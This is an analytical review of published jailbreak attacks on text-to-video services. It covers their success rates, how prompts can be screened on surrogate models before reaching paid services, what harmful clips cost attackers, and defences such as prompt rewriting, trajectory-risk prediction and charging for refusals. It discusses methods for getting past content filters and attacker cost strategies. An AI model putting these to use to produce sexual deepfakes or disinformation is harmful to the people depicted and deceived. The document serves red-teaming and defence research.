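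| Tested by | Target | Benchmark prompts | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pika 1.5 | 47.7% | 14.6% |
| | Luma 1.0 | 32.9% | 10.3% |
| | Kling 1.0 | 29.3% | 7.3% |
| | Open-Sora 1.1, with added filters | 55.7% | 22.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 39.2% | 20.7% |
| | Sora 2 | 32.7% | 16.7% |
| | Seedance | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| | Kling v1 | 35.3% | 18.1% |

DACA did worse than the benchmark's own prompts in all eight tests. On Veo 3.1, an attacker would need about 4.8 DACA prompts per harmful clip, compared with 2.6 benchmark prompts.

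Fang and colleagues got a very different result on CogVideoX-5B, where DACA succeeded on 72.9% of requests within ten queries, or 61.4% if the harmful content had to last through the clip. On the stricter measure, DACA beat the five other published attacks in the test.

The number of tries could explain most of the difference. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 12% would produce DACA's 72.9% success rate after ten queries, and about 15% would produce its 55.4% rate after five. The implied chance is lower over ten queries because the easier requests succeed early, so the average first try must succeed at least 15% of the time. That is within the range Liu and colleagues found and just below the range Peng and colleagues found. Neither team states how many DACA prompts it tried per request, but if each tried only one, the three studies roughly agree.

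This calculation assumes that the ten prompts came in no particular order, as the published figures suggest. For the earlier attacks, every rate after ten queries matches a whole number of the 70 requests, but several rates after five queries do not. DACA's strict rate of 43.4% after five queries, for example, would be 30.4 requests. The team probably averaged over several orderings of the same ten prompts, which would change the results at five queries but not at ten.

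The choice of requests probably helped DACA too, though less. Fang and colleagues left out public figures and copyright, on which DACA succeeded at most 8% of the time in the tests by Peng and colleagues. Averaging Peng and colleagues' results over only the five categories that also appear in the CogVideoX test would raise DACA's success rate by two to seven percentage points, depending on the service. Fang and colleagues also dropped 20 of their original 90 requests, with unknown effect, because at least one attack couldn't supply ten prompts for them.

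The filter in the CogVideoX test was lenient. It checked only the prompt and refused at most 18% of DACA's queries, since about 73% passed and produced a safe video and roughly 10% were strict successes. A commercial service might refuse far more, or withhold some of the harmful videos.

CogVideoX may have suited DACA better than its rivals because the clips lasted only about two seconds. An attack that describes a single scene lost little at that length, while attacks that rely on a sequence of events had almost no time for one. SceneSplit beat DACA by 56.0% to 20.7% on Veo 3.1 but lost to it by 24.3% to 61.4% on CogVideoX, where SceneSplit also had to work without feedback. Short clips might also explain why DACA led only on the strict measure, which requires the harm to last. The harm lasted in 43 of the 51 requests on which DACA succeeded, compared with 40 of 54 for T2V-OptJail.

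More queries can't explain every difference in success rate. For gore, DACA's strict success rate within five queries was only 7% on CogVideoX, although Peng and colleagues report 28% on Veo 3.1. CogVideoX could probably generate gore, since Li and colleagues found that a newer version produced harmful clips for 92% of the benchmark's gore prompts. Either the filter caught DACA's gore prompts, or the rewriting removed too much of the gore.

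Results also vary between teams testing what seems to be the same model. DACA scored 7.3% on Kling in one study and 18.1% in the other. The two teams used different judges and drew their own prompt samples, and they may have run DACA with different language models. With this much variation, a ten-point difference between studies is weak evidence about the targets.

None of the three papers describes rendering DACA's prompts as images first and keeping the ones that worked. Their results therefore show how well a prompt-rewriting method carries over from images to video, but not how much it helps to test prompts on an image generator first. That benefit could be large even if the average DACA prompt does badly.

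### Training on one service and attacking others

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) describes RPG-RT, another attack from image research. RPG-RT uses a language model to rewrite prompts, scores the target's responses by a set of rules, and fine-tunes the language model on the results. Over several rounds, the language model learns which kinds of rewrite work on that target.

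In the SceneSplit tests, Lee and colleagues trained RPG-RT only on Veo 2 to save money, so Veo 2 served as a surrogate for the other four services.

| Service | Benchmark prompts | RPG-RT | SceneSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 (used for training) | 33.1% | 61.8% | 78.2% |
| Kling v1.0 | 37.2% | 57.7% | 78.6% |
| Hailuo | 40.9% | 55.9% | 84.1% |
| Luma Ray2 | 39.5% | 52.3% | 77.2% |
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | 34.1% | 68.6% |

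RPG-RT gained 29 percentage points over the benchmark prompts on Veo 2, 13 to 21 points on Kling, Hailuo and Luma, and only four on Sora 2, or eight of the 220 requests.

Sora 2 was also the hardest target for SceneSplit, but SceneSplit's success rate fell by only 10 points between Veo 2 and Sora 2, while RPG-RT's fell by 28. RPG-RT trailed SceneSplit by 16 points on Veo 2 and by 21 to 35 points on every other target. This suggests that part of what RPG-RT learned was specific to Veo 2. Training RPG-RT on Sora 2 would test this by showing whether the gap closed.

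The size of the gains is less certain than the pattern. RPG-RT had up to 15 tries, so some of its lead over the benchmark prompts would have come from repetition alone. The team also judged some kinds of harm with RPG-RT's own detectors and the rest with GPT-4o, so its success rates may not be strictly comparable with the others in the table.

RPG-RT is a second case of an image attack that works on video only after training on video, so it provides no evidence about image generators as surrogates. It does suggest that one closed video service can partly stand in for another. That would be useful if the surrogate were cheap, but Veo 2 costs $4 for eight seconds of video on Google Cloud. Veo 3.1 Lite costs an eighth as much as Veo 3.1 and may resemble it more closely than another company's model would, but none of the studies discussed here measures how well prompts transfer between the two.

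### Sending the picture to the target

Li and colleagues' DIVA attack, published in September 2026, instead uses the generated image as the clip's first frame. The attacker then knows how the clip will begin, whereas a text prompt may produce different pictures on different generators. They only have to predict what happens next and whether the filters will block the clip.

For each request, DIVA uses local models to choose one of three image-text pairs, because querying the target for each candidate "would be prohibitively expensive". It used 280 clips for the 280 requests in the test. Testing every pair on the service would have taken up to 840.

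| Service | Benchmark prompts | SceneSplit | DIVA, one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 47.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 42.9% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Sora 2 | 41.4% | 58.2% | 62.1% |

The advantage over SceneSplit is clear on Grok Imagine and Hailuo. On Sora 2 it is only 11 requests, which could be chance.

These results don't show how much selection helps, because the team reports no test of a randomly chosen pair on the closed services. If a random pair succeeded 70% of the time on Grok Imagine, the lift would be only 1.1, and selection would reduce the clips needed per success from 1.43 to 1.29. The closest evidence is the earlier test on Wan, where choosing among three pairs did better than using the only one available, but the main text does not give the success rate for a single pair.

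The prediction step probably has limited room to help, because the lift can't reach 2 when the average pair already works more than half the time. It could help more with the requests on which DIVA fails most often, such as those for pornography on Sora 2, where DIVA succeeded on seven of 20.

### From open video models to closed services

An open video model should be a better surrogate than an image generator because its output includes motion. Li and colleagues tested the same three methods on five open models and three closed services. The next table shows how many points SceneSplit gained or lost compared with the benchmark prompts.

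| Model | SceneSplit compared with benchmark prompts |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine (closed) | +17.5 |
| Hailuo 2.3 (closed) | +18.2 |
| Sora 2 (closed) | +16.8 |
| Wan (open) | +3.0 |
| CogVideoX (open) | −4.6 |
| VideoCrafter (open) | −6.5 |
| LTX-Video (open) | −10.0 |
| Open-Sora (open) | −11.4 |

An attacker who compared the two methods on any of the last four models would have chosen the benchmark prompts, which was the wrong choice for all three closed services. LTX-Video and Open-Sora have identical success rates for benchmark prompts in all 14 categories. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. Leaving out both models does not change the pattern much.

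The researchers attribute this to open models' difficulty combining separate scenes into one story. Filters could also explain it. The open models had no filters to block the benchmark's blunt wording, which a closed service may refuse.

If filters are the main reason, adding some to the surrogate should help. Liu and colleagues added a prompt filter and an output filter to Open-Sora. With these filters, the attack methods ranked in the same order on Open-Sora as on Pika, Luma and Kling, with T2V-OptJail first, the benchmark prompts second and DACA last. This is encouraging for attackers, but the comparison covers only three methods, and T2V-OptJail searched for its prompts separately on each target.

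The kinds of request that succeed also differ between models. In tests by Li and colleagues, the benchmark's pornography prompts succeeded 68% of the time on CogVideoX, 38% on Wan and 5% on Sora 2. Across all 14 categories, success rates on Sora 2 have a correlation of 0.53 with those on Wan and 0.17 with those on CogVideoX. Sora 2 was tested on only 20 prompts per category, so both correlations could easily be off by 0.3 or more.

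These comparisons report only an average success rate for each model, so they don't show whether the prompts that work on an open model also work on a closed service. They therefore can't be used to calculate how much screening prompts on an open model would raise the success rate on the closed one, but they do provide an upper limit. The benchmark prompts succeeded on 57% to 68% of requests on the five open models, so keeping only the successful ones could raise the success rate on a closed service by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 at most. The gain might be larger for an attacker choosing among many candidate prompts for one difficult request, because far fewer of them would succeed on the open model.

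### What the surrogate costs to run

An open model is free to download, but rendering takes computing time. If a rented graphics processor costs $2 an hour and makes one clip in five minutes, each test costs about $0.17. That is not much less than Google's cheapest clips, which cost $0.19 for Omni at 360p and $0.24 for silent Veo 3.1 Lite.

At that price, the good surrogate from the earlier example still cuts the cost per success on Veo 3.1 from $64 to about $16. On Lite with sound, it cuts the cost only from $8 to $6.90. The weak surrogate raises the cost on both, to about $81 on Veo 3.1 and $34 on Lite. If the processor took one minute per clip, the weak surrogate would save money on Veo 3.1 but still not on Lite.

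Attackers can use less compute by generating smaller clips. Fang and colleagues rendered 17 frames at 480 × 480 pixels with CogVideoX. Li and colleagues used Wan to make clips of about five seconds at 1280 × 704, which contain roughly 28 times as many pixels. The smaller clips must take much less compute, but they leave out most of the motion that makes a video model preferable to an image generator.

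A surrogate can be worthwhile even when it doesn't save money. With a quota of ten requests a day, cutting the number of clips from 20 to 3.3 lets an attacker finish in one day instead of two and send the provider far fewer suspicious prompts. The 33 local tests would take less than three hours on one processor.

### Measuring the lift directly

To measure transfer, researchers take two groups of prompts from the same pool of candidates, covering the same requests. One group contains prompts that succeeded on the surrogate, and the other is a random sample drawn regardless of the surrogate's results. The researchers send both groups to the target and compare the success rates. Without the random group, a high success rate could mean only that the target is easy to attack.

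The test would be cheap if the surrogate were good. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 30% requires about 35 prompts in each group, and those 70 clips would cost $224 on Veo 3.1 or $28 on Lite. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,200 prompts in each group and cost more than $52,000 on Veo 3.1, but a surrogate that weak is hardly worth measuring. Both sample sizes assume the prompts are independent, so several prompts for the same request would count for less than prompts for different requests.

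Researchers should record how each attempt ended. If the target's prompt filter blocks most of the selected prompts, the surrogate needs a better filter. If the prompts pass but produce harmless clips, the surrogate needs a generator more like the target's. Rendering some prompts several times would show how much of the disagreement between surrogate and target comes from random noise, which no surrogate can predict.

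Li and colleagues may be able to estimate the lift from testing on an open model first without making new clips. DIVA chooses its image and text without consulting the target, so the same pair can go to every model. If the 280 requests in their closed-service test overlap with the 700 in their open-model test, they could count how often a pair that worked on Wan also worked on Sora 2. The gain would probably be small for DIVA, which succeeds 73.7% of the time on Wan and 62.1% on Sora 2. Even if every pair that worked on Sora 2 had also worked on Wan, testing on Wan first would raise the success rate on Sora 2 to only 84% and reduce the Sora 2 clips per success from 1.6 to 1.2.

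## Whether the price of a clip protects a service

Surrogates reduce the number of clips an attacker has to buy, but every attack still needs at least one from the target. The argument that this expense protects a service rests on five premises:

1. The attacker needs many attempts on the target to get one harmful clip.
2. Each attempt costs the attacker a substantial amount.
3. The attacker cannot move that cost to a cheaper system, share it with other people, or reuse what it paid for.
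4. The total comes to more than the clip is worth to the attacker.
5. The attacker has no cheaper way to get the same content.

The premises may hold for only some attackers. A price that stops curious users but not a criminal business would still prevent some harm.

### How many attempts people need

Some requests take many attempts. SceneSplit needed at least 136 for each pornographic clip it got from Sora 2, but that is an extreme case. Two Frames Matter needed 1.7 prompts per harmful clip from Hailuo, and DIVA needed 1.6 or fewer on all three services its designers tested.

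People with no attack software can also succeed quickly. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes an audit of the Sora 2 app by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Two analysts took 20 false news stories circulating at the time and typed each one into the app as a plain statement. Sora made a video for 11 of them at the first attempt. The analysts reworded refused prompts up to twice, which brought the total to 16. If they tried all three wordings for each of the four failures, the audit took 33 to 38 attempts, or a little over two per video.

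Fake news is probably easy to get past a filter. A prompt for a news anchor reading a false story contains little that a filter would block, and the analysts left out six stories about named public officials because Sora's policy was to refuse them. Researchers also told the *Guardian* that they had generated videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, although Sora's terms banned content that promotes violence, according to *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT. The newsletter does not give the number of attempts.

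How many attempts an attacker needs depends heavily on the request. Attackers need the most attempts where the filters already work well, so a high price per clip adds the most to their costs there.

### Who pays for an attempt

Rendering a clip is expensive for the provider, but an attacker pays only what the provider charges. OpenAI launched Sora 2 as a free iPhone app, so NewsGuard's analysts could make their 16 videos without paying. They usually waited less than five minutes for each video, so all 16 probably took less than about 80 minutes to render.

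Subscriptions also weaken the link between attempts and cost, because someone who has already paid for the month can use the rest of their allowance on failed attempts at no extra charge.

The price of a clip is most likely to protect a service against automated attacks through an API, where providers such as Google charge for each second of video. But the attacker may pay nothing for refused prompts.

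### Sharing the cost

Anyone can copy a finished harmful clip for almost nothing. The person who wants a clip may also not be the one who pays to make it. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make fake sexual images of real people. In 41 days of posts from early 2026, they identified 24,105 such files, including 8,203 videos. A small group of active producers kept the board going, and the most prolific made 780 files. The board is not commercial, so requesters generally pay nothing. The producers also share tutorials and customised models, which makes it cheaper for the next person to start.

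Attackers can also lower their costs by sharing prompts. RMIT's newsletter reports that users exchanged prompts for getting around Sora's restrictions on sexual and other content. Suppose one person uses 20 clips to find a prompt that then works half the time, and nine others reuse it. The group needs about 38 clips for ten successes, compared with 200 if each person searched alone. At $3.20 a clip, the cost per person falls from $64 to about $12.

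Results on language models show that a ready-made prompt can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, because whoever wrote it has already done the searching. When He and colleagues tested CodeAttack, a set of fixed templates, on Llama-3.1-8B, one template succeeded on 62% of requests at the first call. Neither PAIR nor Best-of-N had reached that rate after ten calls.

Sharing has limits, however. A prompt written for one scene may not help someone who wants a different one, and a prompt that worked for one person may fail for the next because the generator starts from new noise. Clips of private individuals are also of little use to strangers. In the 4chan study, about 60% of the videos showed people who were not celebrities, and someone who wants a fake video of a classmate cannot use an existing video of someone else. Even so, an experienced producer does not have to relearn everything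 to make the next clip.

### What a clip is worth

BSB, the attack by Peng and colleagues, provides a break-even case. It averaged 2.46 video queries on Veo 3.1 and succeeded on 69.6% of requests. If that average includes failed requests, each success took about 3.5 clips on average (2.46 / 0.696). The earlier estimate of 6.4 clips assumes that the 2.46 average covers only successful requests.

| Price of an eight-second clip | Cost per success at 3.5 clips | Cost per success at 6.4 clips |
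|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 with sound, $3.20 | about $11 | about $20 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite with sound, $0.40 | about $1.40 | about $2.60 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash at 360p, $0.19 | about $0.70 | about $1.20 |

Peng and colleagues tested only the full Veo 3.1, so the other two rows apply only if BSB works equally well on the cheaper models.

Let V be what a harmful clip is worth to the attacker, k the number of clips per success and c the price of a clip. The attack is worth its cost as long as V is greater than k × c, so the price that would deter the attacker is

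$$c = \frac{V}{k}$$

V is hard to estimate. The next table uses invented values of $2 for a casual user, $100 for a persistent individual, and $1,000 for a paid operation, which could earn that much by selling one clip to 50 people for $20 each.

| Attacker | Assumed value of a clip | Deterrent price at 3.5 clips | Deterrent price at 6.4 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | $2 | $0.57 | $0.31 |
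| Persistent individual | $100 | $28 | $16 |
| Paid operation | $1,000 | $283 | $156 |

On these assumptions, the full Veo 3.1 is already too expensive for the casual user, Veo 3.1 Lite is borderline, and Omni at 360p is too cheap to deter anyone. A service would have to charge five to nine times today's Veo 3.1 price to deter the persistent individual, and about 50 to 90 times that price to deter the paid operation.

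The real values could easily be higher. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child abuse imagery online, says in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that many of the images its analysts see come from powerful hardware and methods that "can take months to master". Someone who will spend months learning a technique is unlikely to give up over $11, or perhaps even $100.

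Propaganda can be worth a great deal if it spreads. In October 2025, three fake Sora videos of police pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views in total, according to NewsGuard. An $11 clip that reaches a million people costs about a cent per thousand viewers. Most fake clips presumably reach far fewer people, but a propagandist can afford many failures for each success on that scale.

### What a deterrent price would do to customers

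A customer who makes 20 clips a month on Veo 3.1 pays $64. Prices high enough to deter the persistent individual would raise that bill to between about $310 and $570, and prices high enough to deter the paid operation would raise it to between about $3,100 and $5,700.

Honest customers also throw clips away, because the motion looks wrong or a face changes halfway through. A customer who keeps one clip in four needs about as many clips per usable result as BSB needs per harmful one, on the lower estimate. At $28 a clip, that customer would pay $112 for each usable clip. That price would stop the persistent attacker, but it would also stop the many honest customers to whom a usable clip is worth less than they would have to pay for it.

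A better filter raises the attacker's costs without raising the honest customer's, unless it blocks harmless clips by mistake. If a filter halves the share of attempts that succeed, the attacker needs twice as many clips, while the honest customer needs no more than before. A high price makes each extra attempt more expensive, so it can strengthen a good filter, but it does little to make up for a bad one.

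### Falling prices

Price cuts can quickly weaken this kind of protection. Google has cut the price of Veo 3 Fast to a quarter of the original, so an attack that needs 3.5 clips now costs less than $3 instead of about $11. To keep the attacker's cost at $11, Google would have had to reduce the share of clips that succeed from 28% to about 7%.

The best models have not become cheaper at the same rate. The full Veo 3.1 with sound costs the same as the older Veo 3 did after its price cut. An attacker who wants the newest and most realistic model may see little change in price from year to year, but one who accepts last year's quality can now get something similar for much less.

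A provider could keep prices high to discourage misuse, but it would lose customers to cheaper rivals, and attackers could switch too. Providers also cut prices for commercial reasons unrelated to safety, and each cut makes a service that relies on price for protection less safe.

### Open models as a replacement for the target

Attackers can use open models as surrogates for testing prompts, as described earlier, but they can also use them instead of the closed service. Someone who can make the clip on Wan has no filter to get past and no reason to buy clips from Google.

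Many producers of sexual material already do this. Wan made 66.5% of the videos in the 4chan study, though that figure may not be exact because Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to identify the source of the videos. The figure also doesn't show how many people ran Wan on their own computers, since some versions are sold through an API. Still, Wan is clearly popular with people making material that closed services forbid.

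The evidence on child abuse material supports the same conclusion. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), open-source systems are the "tool of choice" for offenders. Users in some dark web communities advise against cloud-based generators, and some forums ban people who try to use them for this purpose. They say they fear that the provider could trace them. The report does not mention price, so even a free closed service would probably not attract this group.

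The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. It says the open video models released that year immediately became popular with offenders, but warns that the count also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The number of videos made may therefore have risen less than the number found.

Open models may not make the price of closed ones irrelevant, because they are harder to use and not as good. Cui and colleagues note that Wan 2.1 needs 24 GB of graphics memory, three times as much as the image generator SDXL, and that many users don't have it. The Internet Watch Foundation cites an estimate that open models are several months behind commercial ones, although the gap is narrowing. That delay may matter more to someone trying to influence next week's election than to an offender who can wait several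 months.

The 4chan data suggest that the higher cost of video leads some producers to make images instead, while others pay it or use their own hardware. Two thirds of the files in the study were images and one third were videos. On the newer Wan 2.7, a video costs about 17 times as much as an image through the API. If every file had been made at those prices, the videos would have accounted for about 90% of the total bill.

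It is harder to establish what happens when one route closes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines the May 2025 closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual videos. The site shut down within a week of the US House of Representatives passing a law against publishing such material. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used other pornography sections on three similar sites to predict how much deepfake activity each site would have had without the closure and the law. Actual activity stayed at or above the prediction on all three, which suggests that users moved instead of stopping.

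This is only indirect evidence about price, because a closed website is different from an expensive one. The comparison is also weak because new AI video tools came out in the same months and would have increased deepfake posts but not other pornography, even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. On one of the three sites, the rise began before the closure.

The objection that people can use open models is therefore strong for sexual material, since several sources show that they already do. There is less evidence of this for fake news and violence, where people may use whichever closed service is free that month.

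### The case for slowing attackers down

Charging for clips can reduce harm even if it doesn't stop determined attackers. It may discourage people who would misuse a free tool but won't pay for one, and there can be very many of them.

The closest thing to a real test involves images. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that xAI's chatbot Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. On 8 January, X limited the feature to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly, but they do not say by how much.

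About a week later, X also banned requests for real people in revealing clothing, so the paywall was the main new restriction during the first part of the fall. Some of it may have happened anyway as users lost interest or began to worry about the government investigations. The fall was also measured only in images posted on X. Grok's own app and website stayed open, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that people found simple ways around the paywall within hours.

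The paywall also differed from a price per clip in that subscribers did not pay for each image, so it mainly kept out people who would not pay at all. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* pointed out that payment also made the remaining users easier to identify. Even a very low price would have that effect. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, accepted that the paywall might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability" but objected that X would now profit from the abuse.

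Charging per clip could greatly reduce the total volume of video. If the 1.8 million sexualised images of women had been Veo 3.1 Lite clips, they would have cost $720,000, even if every attempt had succeeded. Few people would have joined in as a joke at 40 cents a clip. The people who flooded X with those images were using a tool they already had, so many probably wouldn't have installed an open model instead.

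Delay also gives a provider time to fix weaknesses. On 10 October 2025, NewsGuard's analysts got Sora to show someone resembling Ukraine's president by describing him indirectly. When they retried the prompt on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, it failed every time. OpenAI had presumably blocked it, although random variation could also explain the change. If a provider can fix a weakness in five days, an attack that takes two weeks may never finish.

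Under a quota of ten requests a day, 136 attempts would take two weeks, while BSB's 3.5 to 6.4 clips would take less than a day. The delay comes from the quota rather than the price, since an attacker with enough money could buy six clips in a few minutes if the provider allowed it.

High prices may even make repair harder, because they encourage attackers to work through their failed attempts on surrogate models. The provider then sees three or four suspicious requests instead of a hundred, and is less likely to notice the attack before it succeeds.

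### Expensive clips also limit safety testing

The same prices apply to outside researchers who want to find weaknesses before attackers do. Because of these prices, Lee and colleagues trained RPG-RT on only one service, and Liu and colleagues used only part of a benchmark. Peng and colleagues tested the separate parts of BSB only on Veo 3.1 "due to the high cost of repeated video generation".

Cost probably explains why the three reduced versions of BSB were tested only on Veo 3.1. If their reported averages cover all 700 requests, they used about 8,100 clips, which would cost about $26,000 at $3.20 each. Repeating the test on all four services at the same price would cost more than $100,000. Without those tests, nobody knows whether checking a few clips during the search would help as much on Sora 2 or Kling as it did on Veo 3.1.

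Comparing many attacks would cost even more. When He and colleagues tested eight automated attacks on GPT-4o with 200 requests each, they made about 80,000 calls to the model, judging by their averages. Generating that many clips would cost about $32,000 on Veo 3.1 Lite and $258,000 on Veo 3.1. Researchers can test language models this thoroughly because each call costs so little, but most university budgets can't cover a similar comparison of video attacks.

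Testers also need far more clips than attackers. An attacker can stop after one success. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts of a given kind succeed has to try about 300 of them without any success. One clip for each would cost $960 on Veo 3.1, and covering all 14 categories of T2VSafetyBench would cost about $13,400. If the tester used an attack that makes up to nine attempts per request, and every attempt failed, the cost would rise to about $121,000. The tester would then have to start again when the provider released a new model or changed its filters.

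Providers can test their own services for less because they pay for computing power instead of the retail price. They can also save a set of harmful clips and run each new output filter on them without rendering anything again. But saved clips don't show how well a filter works against someone who changes the prompt after every failure. Testing that requires new clips, which outside researchers have to buy at the same price as attackers unless the provider gives them free or discounted access.

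## What providers can add to the price

Price limits how many attempts an attacker can afford. Fang and colleagues argue that this limit, rather than a shortage of working prompts, holds attackers back, and that defenders can base their plans on it. A provider can make those attempts less useful by lowering the chance that each one succeeds, charging for failures, revealing less when it blocks something, or closing the account before the attacker gets far.

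### Lowering the chance of success

T2VShield, a defence by Liang and colleagues, rewrites risky prompts instead of refusing them. A vision-language model infers what the user probably wants, lists the risky elements, replaces them and checks the result, guided by similar examples retrieved from a pool of 717 harmful and 143 harmless ones. T2VShield then checks the finished video at three time scales, using the whole clip, stretches of about 15 frames and stretches of about five. If the frames or a caption of them look harmful in any stretch, the whole clip counts as unsafe.

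The team tested T2VShield on 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench.

| Model | Success rate without T2VShield | With T2VShield |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 52.9% | 17.2% |
| CogVideoX | 55.6% | 22.4% |
| Pika | 31.3% | 14.7% |
| Luma | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| Kling | 75.5% | 9.1% |

The result for Kling, which looks the most impressive, starts from a rate well above the 29% to 51% that other teams found for benchmark prompts on various versions of Kling. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) retested T2VShield and found rates of 29.5% on Open-Sora and 34.3% on CogVideo, about 12 points worse than in the original tests. The two papers share a first author, so bias from a rival team is unlikely to explain the difference.

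T2VShield adds about 17 seconds per video on one H100 graphics processor. If a clip takes one to two minutes to generate, the customer waits 14% to 28% longer. At $2 an hour for the processor, the extra computation costs the provider about a cent.

The false refusal rate is unknown. The team tested 300 harmless prompts but measured only video quality, which hardly changed. Checking many stretches of a clip gives the detectors many chances to err. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has at least 33 stretches across the three scales. If the detectors wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless stretches, and their errors were independent, they would block about 15% of harmless clips.

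Rewriting can also change harmless videos. The SafeCA tests compared clips generated from the same harmless prompts with and without a defence, on a scale where 1 means identical. T2VShield scored 0.38, so its clips often differed from those the customer would otherwise have received, though they were not necessarily worse.

SafeCA works inside the video model, so only someone who controls the model can use it. It records how strongly words normally influence the picture during generation, then weakens any influence far outside the normal range. In the team's main test, it cut the attack success rate from 54.3% to 23.9% and added only 0.1 seconds per video. SafeCA scored 0.34 on the same similarity test, slightly worse than T2VShield, although the team criticises prompt rewriting for distorting what users ask for.

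Retraining the model can reduce video quality much more. When Liang and colleagues trained CogVideoX to answer harmful prompts with a warning video, the attack success rate fell to zero. But on harmless prompts, a measure of how far its videos were from real ones rose from 475 to 1,268.

### Predicting how a scene will end

A prompt can be harmless as written and still lead to a harmful video. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men having a heated argument in a parking lot, which a video model may turn into a fight. The paper's defence tries to predict such outcomes before the service renders anything.

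A language model separates the people, setting and style from the action, and divides the action into a beginning, a middle and an end. It rates three risks at each moment k, from 0 to 1:

- content risk, if the moment is harmful in itself
- transition risk, if the change from the previous moment is an escalation towards harm
- prospective risk, if the scene would become harmful by continuing

The overall risk is the highest of the three:

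$$r_k = \max\left(r_k^{(c)}, r_k^{(t)}, r_k^{(p)}\right)$$

TrajShield rewrites the action from the first moment this risk exceeds a threshold. It keeps the setting, the people and everything before that moment. In the parking lot, the argument might end in a tense standoff. If the risk never exceeds the threshold, the prompt goes through unchanged.

The team tested TrajShield on 700 benchmark prompts for each of six services.

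| Service | Success rate without TrajShield | With TrajShield |
|---|---|---|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 18.1% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 17.6% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 18.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 16.0% |
| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 20.9% |

The average success rate fell by 52 percentage points. If these rates applied to every attempt, an attacker would need 5.6 clips per success instead of 1.4, which would raise the cost of each success as much as quadrupling the price per clip.

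The starting rates don't fit well with the results of other tests. Peng and colleagues got 39.2% on Veo 3.1 and 32.7% on Sora 2 with the same number of prompts from the same benchmark. Zou and colleagues report 96% for pornography on Sora 2, while the DIVA study found 5%. Human raters agreed closely with the TrajShield team's automatic judge, so the judge is probably not the only reason for the differences. The team may have chosen different prompts or reached the services through routes with weaker filters. If the true rate on Sora 2 is about a third, TrajShield can't lower it by anywhere near 70 points.

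Zou and colleagues also tested TrajShield on prompts from four attacks: SceneSplit, SPARK, DACA and Ring-A-Bell, which was designed for image generators. TrajShield reduced success rates to between about 6% and 21%. Without it, SPARK's success rate on Sora 2, for example, was 95.1%.

The paper gives no figures for how much delay TrajShield adds or how many harmless prompts it rewrites. On 300 descriptions of everyday activities, the videos matched the prompts about as well with TrajShield as without it. Those prompts are an easy test, though. A director who wants a stage fight or a boxing club that wants an advertisement is much more likely to get a video with the action removed.

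Neither team reports an attack that revised its prompts after each failure against the defended service. Even repeated attempts without such revision could weaken the protection. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of nine attempts would succeed for about 83% of requests. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but an attacker who learned from failures how the defence rewrites prompts could raise it.

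### Charging for refusals

When a provider refunds blocked attempts, a refusal costs the attacker nothing, but a rewritten prompt produces a harmless clip that the attacker has to pay for. Several companies have given such refunds. Luma returns the credits automatically, according to Manoila. Kaiber, which offers several companies' models, does too, according to its help page *Why was my generation blocked due to content moderation?* Runway also refunded credits in May 2025, but warned that this could change.

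Charging for refusals would have a similar effect. In the earlier example with a 5% success rate, charging for every attempt rather than only for delivered clips would raise the cost per success on Veo 3.1 from $12.80 to $64.

The average honest customer would pay much less extra. Even in the worst category of OpenAI's Sora 2 tests, where the output checks blocked 5.4% of harmless clips, paying for blocked clips would add only about 6% to the cost of each delivered clip. But the extra cost would fall mainly on people whose subjects, such as horror films or war history, resemble forbidden ones.

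A charge for blocked prompts would also fall on developers, who pay for the prompts their users send. In *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, a customer on OpenAI's forum complained of losing video credits on prompts that OpenAI had blocked before generation began. The customer warned that an app could quickly lose its whole balance if its users sent many forbidden prompts.

A monthly allowance of free refusals would protect most honest individuals, though it might be too small for a popular app. It would also do little against an attacker who has already used a surrogate model to filter out the obvious failures.

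### Telling the attacker less

Providers could stop saying which filter blocked an attempt and why. Luma's "generation failed" message already covers both moderation and technical faults.

There is some evidence from language models that this helps. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that chooses its next strategy from the model's previous response, succeeded on 92.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B but only 38.5% and 16.0% on two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' "highly uniform refusal responses" may have given the attack too little to learn from. The success rate of Best-of-N fell much less, from 96.0% to 92.0% and 71.0%, which fits this explanation because Best-of-N ignores refusals. But a fixed set of templates doesn't learn from refusals either, and its success rate fell from 56.5% to 26.5% and zero, so the gpt-oss models must also be harder to attack for other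 reasons.

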